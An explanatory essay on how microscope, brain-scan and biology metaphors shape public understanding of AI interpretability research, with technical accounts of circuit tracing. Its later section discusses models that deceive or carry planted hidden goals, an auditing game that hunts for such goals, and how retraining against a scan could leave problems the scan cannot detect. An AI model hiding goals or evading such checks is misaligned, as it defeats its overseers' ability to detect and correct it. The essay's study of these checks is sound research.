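# Microscope, MRI and biology metaphors in public communication about AI interpretability

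## What interpretability researchers do, and how a metaphor makes a claim

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. A neural network is a computer program that consists mostly of numbers, called parameters, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the program does well at some task. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one kind of neural network, the large language model. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Developers write the training procedure, but for the most part they do not know how the resulting parameters produce a given answer. The survey covers mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to identify the parts of a network and the steps by which they produce an output.

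The public mostly learns about interpretability research through comparisons to a microscope, a brain scan, mind reading, the biology of an unfamiliar organism, or an opened black box. In a couple of pages, *Unlocking AI understanding*, an explainer for business customers from Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares the company's model to the human brain, the model's neurons to letters of the alphabet, and the company's methods to MRI and EEG. Judging such comparisons takes some knowledge of what the researchers do and of what a comparison commits its author to.

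### From text to activations

A language model computes with numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a numeric identifier. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and converts to 359, 71 and 66291. The model then replaces each identifier with a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training.

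The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to what it received. *CircuitSteer* (2026), a paper on controlling models, gives the rule as $h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$, where $h_l$ is the vector entering layer $l$ and $F_l$ is that layer's computation. Part of the computation, called attention, brings in information from earlier text. The vector for "bat" may at first carry traces of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal part if "baseball" came up earlier. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks a token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

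A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Anyone who runs the model can save all of them, and engineers understand the hardware and the arithmetic, as Keller and Eisenmann point out. But there is no guide to what the numbers mean. Training does not arrange them for people to read, and it sometimes produces methods that nobody would have guessed. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) mention a small model that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would solve this with simple carrying, but the model learned a procedure based on Fourier transforms, a tool for analysing waves. Researchers understood the procedure only in retrospect.

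### Why one neuron responds to several things

The neuron is the obvious place to start reading a network. It is a single unit whose activation is one number, and it shares little more than a name with the biological cell. In an example from Barez and colleagues, an easily readable neuron would have a large activation when the current word is "blue" and one close to zero otherwise, and raising or lowering the activation would move the output towards or away from blue things.

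Keller and Eisenmann recount a 2023 project in which researchers had GPT-4 write short descriptions of the neurons in a much smaller model, GPT-2, such as "this neuron activates for military related words". The descriptions matched the neurons' behaviour well, with a correlation of at least 0.8, for only a little over 1,000 of roughly 307,000 neurons. Many of the others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. One well-known neuron in an image classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

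The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the convenient case in which each neuron stands for one thing, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve, and then shows that small networks could use superposition instead.

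An example with two neurons and three concepts shows how this can work. The activations of the two neurons are the axes of a graph, and each concept is an arrow of length 1, with the three arrows 120 degrees apart. When only concept A is present, a measurement along A's arrow gives 1, and a measurement along B's or C's gives −½. Setting negative readings to zero then recovers the right answer. If A and B are present together, the reading for each is only ½. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. The scheme therefore works as long as the concepts seldom occur together, but individual neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in more than one concept.

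### Features, circuits and tests

Researchers therefore look for patterns across many neurons. A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers associate with one concept. In its Claude 3 Sonnet model, Anthropic found a feature that became active on prompts about famous bridges in San Francisco or red suspension bridges, and called it the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Neurons are built into the network, whereas *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes features as "hypotheses about variables used by the model".

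Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability work into three steps that would apply equally to an engine: decompose the system into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the description.

The usual tool for decomposition is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a short list of active features. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activation vector $h$ into a much longer list, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero and training pushes nearly all the entries to zero. The second half, the decoder, uses the few remaining entries to rebuild the original vector approximately, as $\hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$. For a sentence about fog over San Francisco, the list might contain a few dozen active entries, including one for the bridge. The list also depends on the text researchers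 used to train the autoencoder. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good entry for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat-formatted text had one.

The entries come without names, so a person or another language model reads passages that strongly activate an entry and proposes a label. Researchers can then look for circuits, sets of connected features or neurons that together carry out one computation. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt, showed a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin.

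Labels and diagrams can be wrong, so researchers validate them with an intervention, in which they change an internal activation to see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. If Texas is the middle step, suppressing the Texas feature should make "Austin" a less likely answer. This test is needed because a pattern can match a concept without affecting what the model does. Keller and Eisenmann describe a classifier that separated true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using only the activations at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. They conclude that the model itself determines whether a statement is true. Barez and colleagues argue that such a classifier shows what an outsider can extract from the activations, and that an intervention is needed to show that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) adds that even an intervention may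 establish that a component matters without showing what it does.

Steering is an intervention that holds a feature high or low to change how the model behaves. In a common version, a researcher takes a direction $v$, scales it by a strength $\lambda$ and adds it at one layer, $h' = h + \lambda v$, without changing the parameters. When Anthropic amplified the bridge feature in a 24-hour public demonstration, "Golden Gate Claude" brought up the bridge in response to almost any query. The demonstration is striking but limited as evidence. Barez and colleagues note that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it.

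### How a metaphor carries a claim

A metaphor describes one thing, the target, in terms of another, usually more familiar thing, the source. Lakoff and Johnson (1980), in *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System*, argued that people structure most abstract concepts this way, and that the source brings its implications with it. For example, English speakers talk of spending, investing and budgeting time, and so treat it as limited and valuable, like money. The mapping is always partial, and Lakoff and Johnson think each metaphor hides more than it highlights. Describing ideas as commodities highlights that people can sell them, but hides that ideas are born, develop and die. Describing ideas as people highlights those features instead.

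One of their examples is "understanding is seeing", as when people see a point, get the whole picture or have an insight. This makes visual metaphors for interpretability unusually persuasive. A reader who hears that researchers can now see inside a model is already inclined to believe that the researchers understand it.

Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, proposed that people interpreting an analogy keep the relations between objects and drop the objects' attributes. A student who learns that the hydrogen atom is like the solar system concludes that the electron revolves around the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow. People drop some relations too. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planets, but only "more massive" carries over to the nucleus. Gentner attributes this to mass being part of a connected system with distance, attraction and orbit, in which a change to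 one affects the others. Temperature is not part of that system.

This process also produces new beliefs, because when something in the source fits the connected system but has no known counterpart in the target, people assume that the target has one. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, calls these assumptions candidate inferences and stresses that they may be false, so people have to check them against what they know of the target. A physicist can do that for the atom, but someone who knows neural networks only from the metaphor has very little to check against.

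Anthropic's alphabet comparison gets one relation right, since neurons, like letters, mostly acquire meaning in combination. But it also suggests that a model has one fixed alphabet to be discovered, and what sparse autoencoders find depends on their training text, which counts against that. In *Beware of phantom metaphors*, Taber advises science teachers to state which features of a comparison carry over and to discuss the ones that could mislead. Doing so would help here.

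Scientists also use metaphors in their own research. *Historical Dismissal and Neglect of Metaphor by Science and Philosophy* summarises the work of the philosopher Mary Hesse, who sorted the properties in a scientific analogy into those the two systems share, those they don't share, and those not yet settled. The unsettled ones give researchers something to test. In interpretability, the word "neuron" gave researchers an idea to test. Sharkey and colleagues trace the early studies of single units to the Neuron Doctrine in neuroscience, which treats the individual nerve cell as the basic unit of the nervous system. The metaphor turned out to be wrong on that point, but it was useful because researchers tried the idea on artificial networks, ran into polysemantic neurons, and moved on to patterns.

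Public audiences don't test a metaphor in this way, and it may have purposes other than explanation. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin called metaphors that attract funding "promotional metaphors", and *Historical Dismissal and Neglect* applies the term to some descriptions of the genome as a "book of life". According to *A (metaphorical) moment for RNA-based biotechnology*, such phrases suggested that sequencing the genome would lead almost automatically to understanding how humans work.

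The same metaphor can shape both scientists' theories and what they tell the public. *Understanding immunity* describes how talk of armies and invaders has done this in immunology. Wording can also shift within a single document. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) points to a paper on chain-of-thought prompting, a technique that gets a model to write out intermediate steps. The paper puts "reasoning" in scare quotes in its text but not in its title.

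### Four questions for each image

Writers seldom say how much of a comparison they mean. Readers have to work out whether it implies that the view is direct, that the view is complete, and that somebody has checked the interpretation, as well as what kind of thing it implies the model is.

The temperature map in an evening weather forecast shows that the questions can have different answers for the same image. The map gives an indirect view, though it looks like a photograph, because instruments at scattered stations took readings and a computer filled in the areas between them. It is also incomplete, since it shows one quantity near the ground and omits the wind at ten kilometres, but that doesn't matter to a viewer choosing a coat. It is easy to check, because anyone can compare yesterday's forecast with today's thermometer. If the map has fronts drawn on it, it also suggests a picture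 of what weather is, because meteorologists took the word "front" from the battle lines of the First World War, but a viewer can use the fronts without thinking of weather as a battle.

Researchers can read a language model's activations exactly, but they reach features only through an autoencoder and a label, either of which could have come out differently. Whether their view is direct therefore depends on what they claim to see. *Everyone knows what science is…until you ask* contrasts two metaphors for science that differ on this point. In one, scientists read the book of nature, where the information is already there. In the other, they do construction work, building and revising knowledge. Microscope, scan and mind-reading metaphors belong with the first, because they imply that the information is already there to be seen.

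An explanation's completeness is the share of a model's computation that it accounts for, under a stated way of measuring it. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can correctly identify one pathway, such as a component that retrieves facts about Paris, and miss others that contribute to the same answer. Most current methods for finding circuits also explain the choice of only a single token, while a chatbot's reply may contain hundreds.

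Barez and colleagues report that researchers often validate interpretability methods by whether the results seem intuitively plausible, without rigorous testing. Comparing a method to an established instrument, such as a microscope, can hide this weakness, because the instrument's reputation comes from its use on things other than AI models.

Better measurement may not settle what the model is. Anthropic's interpretability team page says that models like Claude "talk in words but think in numbers". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) relays a warning from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell that phrases such as "AI thinks" can mislead the public and even scientists. It also relays a plainer alternative, which is to say that a system's output contains the answer instead of saying that the system knows it. Keller and Eisenmann agree that researchers should be careful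 with their language, but they hold that cognitive abilities come in degrees and that it is premature to rule out understanding in language models. The "numbers" in Anthropic's phrase are not in doubt, since anyone who runs the model can save them, but people still disagree about whether "think" is the right verb for what the model does with them.

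## The microscope: seeing the parts of a model

The microscope comparison began as an argument researchers made to one another. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) observed that several sciences began when a new instrument let people see finer detail. Microscopes revealed cells and X-ray crystallography revealed DNA, giving scientists new things to study as well as a sharper view of the old ones. The team, mostly at OpenAI, wondered whether deep learning had reached a similar, if more modest, point.

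The researchers studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Some of its neurons seemed to detect curves, and the team offered seven kinds of evidence that they did. For example, they rotated the images that activated one curve neuron and watched its activation fall as activation rose in the neuron for the next orientation. They also examined the weights, the parameters that connect one neuron to the next, and worked out how the network assembles a curve from smaller pieces. Then they built a new curve-detecting circuit by setting its weights by hand. The microscope comparison fits this work fairly well, because the researchers examined the network's own neurons and weights.

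The team acknowledged that such analogies can go wrong. In 1839 Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. Biologists still accept two of them, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, turned out to be "horribly wrong". Olah and colleagues put forward three speculative claims in the same spirit, including that features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They also took comfort from the microscope's slow start, since by their account it languished for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, his drawings of what he had seen through one. Colleagues who worried that their work looked unscientific could remember that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result too.

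Companies then began to use the word for their tools. In April 2020 OpenAI introduced OpenAI Microscope, a collection of visualisations of every significant layer and neuron in eight image models. The meaning shifted with Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a set of sparse autoencoders for the company's Gemma 2 language models. Its users look at features that a second network has learned, not at the model's own neurons. Google gave this difference little attention in its publicity. *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* described Gemma Scope as "acting like a powerful microscope" that zooms in on points within the model. When Gemma Scope 2 followed, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it lets researchers look inside models and "see what they're thinking about". The model card for *Gemma Scope 2*, which is for people who will use the tool, puts "microscope" in quotation marks and adds "of sorts".

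Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) was built around the image of "a kind of AI microscope". Written for general readers, it summarised two technical papers, both of which drew press coverage. One set out a method called circuit tracing, and the other applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the second, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues wrote that they wanted a microscope so they could look at a model with few assumptions and perhaps be surprised, instead of testing ideas they already had. They were sometimes surprised. According to Anthropic, the researchers set out to show that Claude does not plan its rhymes in advance, but found evidence that it does.

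### Tracing an answer from Dallas to Austin

In the Dallas example, the prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku might first identify the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence from its training text. The output is the same either way, so the researchers had to look inside the model to tell which had happened.

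Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which uses neurons to process each token position separately. Circuit tracing begins by training a substitute for the MLPs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had already explored the transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input using only a few active features. A transcoder therefore imitates a step of the computation. The related sparse autoencoder can't serve as a substitute because it only reconstructs the activations it receives.

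Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the model's activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^{\ell}$ for the vector entering at layer $\ell$, the feature activations are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}),$$

where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The predicted MLP output adds up contributions from every layer so far:

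$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

Training penalises both wrong predictions and too much feature activity. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on each token, on average.

The researchers then replace the MLPs with the transcoder and call the result a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. In a small 18-layer model used for development, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts.

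That is too loose to explain one particular answer, so the team builds a closer copy for each prompt. They run the original model on the Dallas sentence, measure how far off the transcoder's predictions are, and add the differences back as error terms. They also keep the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run. The copy's output now matches the original's exactly, but because these corrections guarantee the match, it isn't evidence that the copy arrives at "Austin" in the same way.

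With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another becomes simple arithmetic. The influence of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

the activation of the source times the weight of the connection. To take made-up numbers, a Dallas feature with activation 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a Texas feature contributes 2 to it. The sum of all such contributions, including those from error terms, determines whether the Texas feature becomes active. An error term has no inputs of its own, so a researcher who traces an influence back to one has to stop there.

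These influences make up the attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software prunes the ones that matter least to the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. People then label the remaining features by hand and group those that seem to play the same role. The "Texas" group for the Dallas prompt includes a feature that is active on text about Texan law and government, though that detail hardly matters here. In the finished diagram, Dallas leads to Texas and "capital" leads to a group labelled "say a capital". Texas and "say a capital" then both promote "say Austin".

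These findings come from the copy, so Lindsey and colleagues tested them by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model finished the sentence with something that was not a capital. They also traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas to find which features stood for California. When they turned the Texas features down and the California features up on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

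Lindsey and colleagues report that the two-step route coexists with a shortcut, a direct connection from Dallas features to Austin features. Anthropic's public post omits the shortcut and describes the model as combining independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". The Sacramento test is good evidence that the model uses a Texas step, but the model could pass it while also using a memorised association.

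### A copy under the lens

A biologist at a microscope looks at the specimen itself, whereas an attribution graph shows the replacement model, which is a copy of Claude. Lindsey and colleagues accept that the graph provides only hypotheses about Claude. A reader who knows only the microscope metaphor has no reason to suspect that the graph shows a copy.

The copy also takes its attention patterns from the original model, so the graph cannot explain them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on text following "(b)". It doesn't show how the model picked out 1945, because that happens in attention. The team found many prompts on which this gap made their graphs "essentially useless". Dallas was a favourable case, and they estimated that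 the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The transcoder learns a list of features, called a dictionary. A biologist with a better lens expects to see the same cell in more detail, but a bigger dictionary can divide the model up differently. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found only features that were active on some of the prompts, and features from larger dictionaries tended to be more specific. A dictionary may also contain odd categories, such as US cities except New York and Los Angeles, because narrower features cover the missing cases.

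The type of transcoder also affects the graph. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version collapsed them all into features at the first layer. That makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model builds up the signal step by step, the graph hides this.

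*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a more serious version of this problem. The experimenters built a toy model that computes with true-or-false values, so they knew its real circuit. Cross-layer transcoders could rewrite a circuit of several steps as a sum of single steps, which reproduced the behaviour but showed the wrong pathway. Common ways of rewarding sparsity encouraged this. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary. A tool with this bias would tend to miss intermediate steps, not invent them, so in the Dallas example the Texas step is probably real, but the direct link from Dallas to Austin might come from the tool.

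The microscope metaphor also implies that a model has parts with natural boundaries, like a cell's membrane. In a note, Lindsey and colleagues warn against taking the analogy between features and cells too literally, since cells are well defined and the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

### How real microscopes earned trust

These objections compare circuit tracing with an idealised microscope. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who knew real microscopes better, asked "Do we see through a microscope?" in 1981, as Franklin (1993) recalls in *Experimental Questions*. Hacking discussed the question at greater length in *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*. His argument was partly a reply to Bas van Fraassen, who held that people can see Jupiter's moons through a telescope, because they could in principle travel there and look, but cannot see a blood platelet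 through a microscope, because nobody can shrink to its size.

Hacking's history of the microscope is less flattering than the one in *Zoom In*. After Hooke, microscopes barely improved for a long time and became a toy for wealthy English people. In 1800 Xavier Bichat, often regarded as the founder of the study of living tissues, would not have one in his laboratory. Hacking thinks this was sensible, because lenses then mostly showed their own distortions. As late as the 1860s, scientists were debating whether certain globules, which were in fact artefacts, were part of living matter. By this account, few memorable discoveries came from microscopes until after 1860, so the wait after Hooke was closer to two centuries than to fifty years.

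Even good microscopes gave an indirect view of the specimen. Most living material is transparent, so biologists stained it with dyes that usually killed the cell and often damaged its structure. In 1873 Ernst Abbe explained that an ordinary light microscope forms its image by recombining diffracted light, which the naked eye does not do. Hacking nonetheless thought that people see with a microscope when the image is a good map of the interactions between the specimen and the radiation. In his view, someone looking at an accurate picture of a cell, painted on a screen from earlier study, sees only a drawing.

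Attribution graphs fall somewhere between the two. A fixed calculation builds the full graph from activations that the original model produced on the prompt, so the full graph can fairly be called a map. The diagrams in papers and blog posts are closer to the painted cell, because people chose the groups, wrote the labels and left out most of the connections. Lindsey and colleagues call these diagrams subjective simplifications.

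According to Hacking, practice persuaded biologists. One of his headings is "Don't just peer: interfere". A microscopist who pushes a glass needle into a cell and sees fluid ooze out exactly where the needle is has better reason to believe the cell is real than someone who only looks. Hacking also relied on agreement between unrelated instruments, success in removing artefacts, an understanding of the optics, and biochemistry.

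Interventions on a language model are in some respects better than injecting a cell with a needle under a microscope. Researchers can change any activation by an exact amount and rerun the same prompt as often as they like, without damaging the model. The Sacramento result is the kind of evidence Hacking had in mind, since inserting features from one prompt into another produced a predictable new answer.

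Other interventions are weaker evidence. The glass needle is independent of the lens, but researchers here change the model along directions supplied by the transcoder. They also hold part of the model at set values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some effects on features before that layer will agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole group of features at once, check whether the effects go in the expected direction, and report the layer at which the effect is largest. They call this degree of validation "very coarse".

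They also tested the graph more systematically. Across pairs of features, the influence the graph predicted had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. They then made the same change in the copy and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. So interventions support particular claims, such as the role of Texas, much better than they support the whole graph.

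Agreement between instruments is harder to get. Hacking's example comes from his first experience in a laboratory, where an electron microscope showed small dark dots in blood platelets. His mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that the dots were artefacts. Skaer mounted the platelets on a metal grid with lettered squares so that he could find the same spot again. He then photographed them with a fluorescence microscope, which works on quite different physical principles. The dots were in the same places, and within five minutes Skaer knew he had been wrong.

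The nearest equivalent for Dallas comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They traced the same kind of city, state and capital question using a model's own neurons, with no learned dictionary. Small sets of neurons handled particular steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and steering them changed the answer. This makes it unlikely that the intermediate step is an artefact of transcoders. The evidence is still weaker than Skaer's result, because they studied Llama 3.1 8B instead of Claude and because the methods overlap, as both hold attention patterns fixed when calculating influence. Neuronpedia hosts replications of attribution graphs by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, but repeating a method cannot expose an error built into it.

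The lettered grid could also be used to test a microscope. Its makers drew it large, in pen and ink, and shrank it photographically, so they knew what the microscope should show. Interpretability researchers can similarly test their tools on a network whose workings they already know. The toy model with true-or-false values was such a test, and the cross-layer transcoder did not reliably pass it.

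Arithmetic lets researchers partly check feature labels in real models. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded which sums activated each feature. They found that some of the labels they had given after reading example passages were wrong. One feature they had thought represented answers ending in 5 actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. A feature labelled "harmful request" can't be checked this way, because nobody can list every possible case.

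## The MRI and the brain scan: a medical check-up for AI

A microscope is for looking at parts, while a medical scan has the more practical purpose of finding out whether something is wrong with the patient. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the same purpose for interpretability research. Amodei wrote that the field had spent years trying to create the equivalent of a highly accurate MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model".

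The long-run aim is a "brain scan" for the most advanced models that would have a high probability of finding many kinds of problem. Amodei's list includes tendencies to lie or seek power, openings for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions), and the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Developers would use the scan alongside training, much as a doctor might order an MRI to diagnose a disease, prescribe a drug, and then order another MRI to check the treatment's progress. Amodei thought such tests would probably become a key part of how Anthropic evaluates and releases its most capable models. He compares questioning a model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Questioning is not enough, because a deceptive model can give reassuring answers.

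Amodei would "bet strongly" on a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The urgency came from a forecast that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready. Amodei used this to argue for US controls on chip exports to China, since a lead of a year or two might leave time to finish the MRI. Although the phrase "MRI for AI" suggests an established procedure, Amodei opposed any law requiring companies to perform one, because the practice was so undeveloped that it wasn't clear what the law should require.

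### A picture, a map of activity and a test

Hospitals and laboratories use MRI for several purposes, and the metaphor doesn't distinguish between them. An ordinary MRI scan uses a magnetic field and radio waves to produce a picture of the body's structure. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood flow and oxygen while a person does a task, and researchers infer from these changes which parts of the brain are more active. Doctors can also use a scan as a diagnostic test, and then they need to know how often its results are correct.

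Developers know more about a model's structure than the MRI metaphor suggests. They have an exact copy of every parameter, whereas no scanner can produce an equivalent record of the connections in a living brain. But they lack an explanation of what the parameters do. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

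The comparison with functional MRI also understates how precisely researchers can measure a neural network. Functional MRI tracks blood flow, a slow and indirect sign of what nerve cells are doing, whereas researchers can record a network's activations exactly. In both cases, the difficulty is interpreting the measurements. A feature that becomes active when a model lies might also become active when the model summarises a crime novel, so finding it active doesn't establish that the model is lying. Neuroscientists know this problem well, and brain images have also been oversold.

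Diagnosis is the strongest of these claims. Researchers can learn from a picture without knowing its error rate, but a company that relies on a check-up to decide whether to release a model needs to know how many bad models would pass. People trust hospital tests because doctors have used them on patients whose condition they could confirm in some other way. Calling an interpretability test an "MRI for AI" invites the same trust, although the test has no such record.

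### What a positive result would mean

Three numbers determine how reliable a test result is. Sensitivity is the share of affected cases that the test flags. Specificity is the share of unaffected cases that it does not flag. The base rate is the share of all cases that are affected.

In an invented example, developers scan 1,000 models, 10 of which have a hidden goal. The scan flags 9 of the 10, a sensitivity of 90%. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, so its specificity is 95%. The results, rounded to whole models, are as follows.

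| | Hidden goal | No hidden goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| Passed | 1 | 940 | 941 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 59 flagged models have a hidden goal, or about 15%, even though the test sounds accurate. With sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and base rate $p$, the general formula is

$$P(\text{hidden goal} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{sp}{sp + (1-c)(1-p)}.$$

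If half of the models had hidden goals, the same scan would flag 450 of those and 25 of the others, so about 95% of the flags would be correct. Nobody knows what share of real models have hidden goals.

Developers would care even more about the models that pass. In the example, 1 in 941 of these has a hidden goal, compared with 1 in 100 before the scan, so a pass is reassuring. But if the scan caught only 3 of the 10 models with hidden goals, about 947 models would pass, including the other 7. The risk from a model that passed would then be only slightly lower than the risk from an unscanned one.

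The value of a clean result depends on the scan's sensitivity, and to measure that, researchers need models they know to be affected. Doctors can often confirm a diagnosis with a biopsy, or by waiting to see whether the patient becomes ill. Researchers have no equivalent of a biopsy for a model's goals. If they train a goal into a model on purpose, they know it is there, but they have no such record of a goal that arose by itself during ordinary training. Models caught misbehaving are a partial exception, but a collection of them would leave out any model that hid its goal well, which is the kind the scan is meant to detect.

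If developers keep retraining a model until its scan comes back clean, they may end up with a model whose problem the scan can't detect. The second MRI in Amodei's analogy carries no such risk, because repeated scans don't make a tumour look healthy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, gives the example of a lie detector that only recognises explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could get an excellent score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

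### Searching for a planted goal

The closest thing to a trial of the check-up is an "auditing game" that Anthropic ran in 2025. As Amodei describes it, a "red team" deliberately gave a model an alignment problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" had to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some of those teams made good use of interpretability tools. Google DeepMind describes the same work as giving a model a hidden goal through fine-tuning (extra training after the main run) and having researchers who did not know the goal try to extract it.

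This is a fair test of whether investigators can find something they were not told about, and it has a right answer, which most interpretability research lacks. A handful of searches of one model can't establish the tools' sensitivity, the share of hidden goals they would find. The game couldn't measure specificity either, because the blue teams knew that something was wrong, so it couldn't show how often they would have "found" a goal in a healthy model. The exercise was more like giving medical students a difficult case than scanning a patient, because people used interpretability tools as part of a wider investigation. A team's success is therefore only partly evidence for the tools.

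It is also unclear how well results on planted goals carry over to natural ones. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's researchers value artificial test models because they provide a known answer, but warn that these models are different enough from the most advanced systems that a study may pick up quirks that do not generalise. A developer who plants a goal through brief fine-tuning may leave traces that months of ordinary training would not.

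### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's team had already tried its tools on a more practical task, detecting users' harmful intent. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in March 2025 on whether sparse autoencoders could help. They argued that if an autoencoder's features are close to the concepts the model really uses, a detector built from a few of those features should work well on unfamiliar cases, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

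The alternative was a linear probe, one of the simplest tools. It multiplies each number in the activation vector $h$ by a learned weight, then adds up the results and a constant, $w \cdot h + b$. If the total is above a threshold, the probe classifies the input as harmful. The autoencoder version did the same with only a few of the autoencoder's features. Both used Gemma 2 9B, with the best results at layer 20.

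The researchers trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 of other kinds, including jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They made the task harder by putting harmful text inside some harmless requests, such as a request to convert a dangerous passage to capital letters. A detector therefore could not succeed just by recognising alarming words.

The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could fit them, but did distinctly worse than the linear probes on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also gave a linear probe the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. The probe did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder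 was discarding information about harmful intent.

The autoencoders' one success was helping the team notice that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. This slightly counted against the autoencoders in the comparison, because the team then removed these differences, which the linear probes might otherwise have learned by mistake. The autoencoders' advantage in spotting such patterns may also be small. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found them about as well with simpler methods. Their accompanying post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that autoencoder probes did not consistently beat the alternatives under difficult conditions.

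Smith and colleagues gave fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool. They could not tell whether the autoencoder had missed the model's concept of harmful intent or whether the model had no single concept of it. The linear probe resembles a blood test for one substance. It works very well when researchers know what they are looking for and have thousands of labelled examples, but they lack both that knowledge and those examples when they give a model a check-up for hidden goals.

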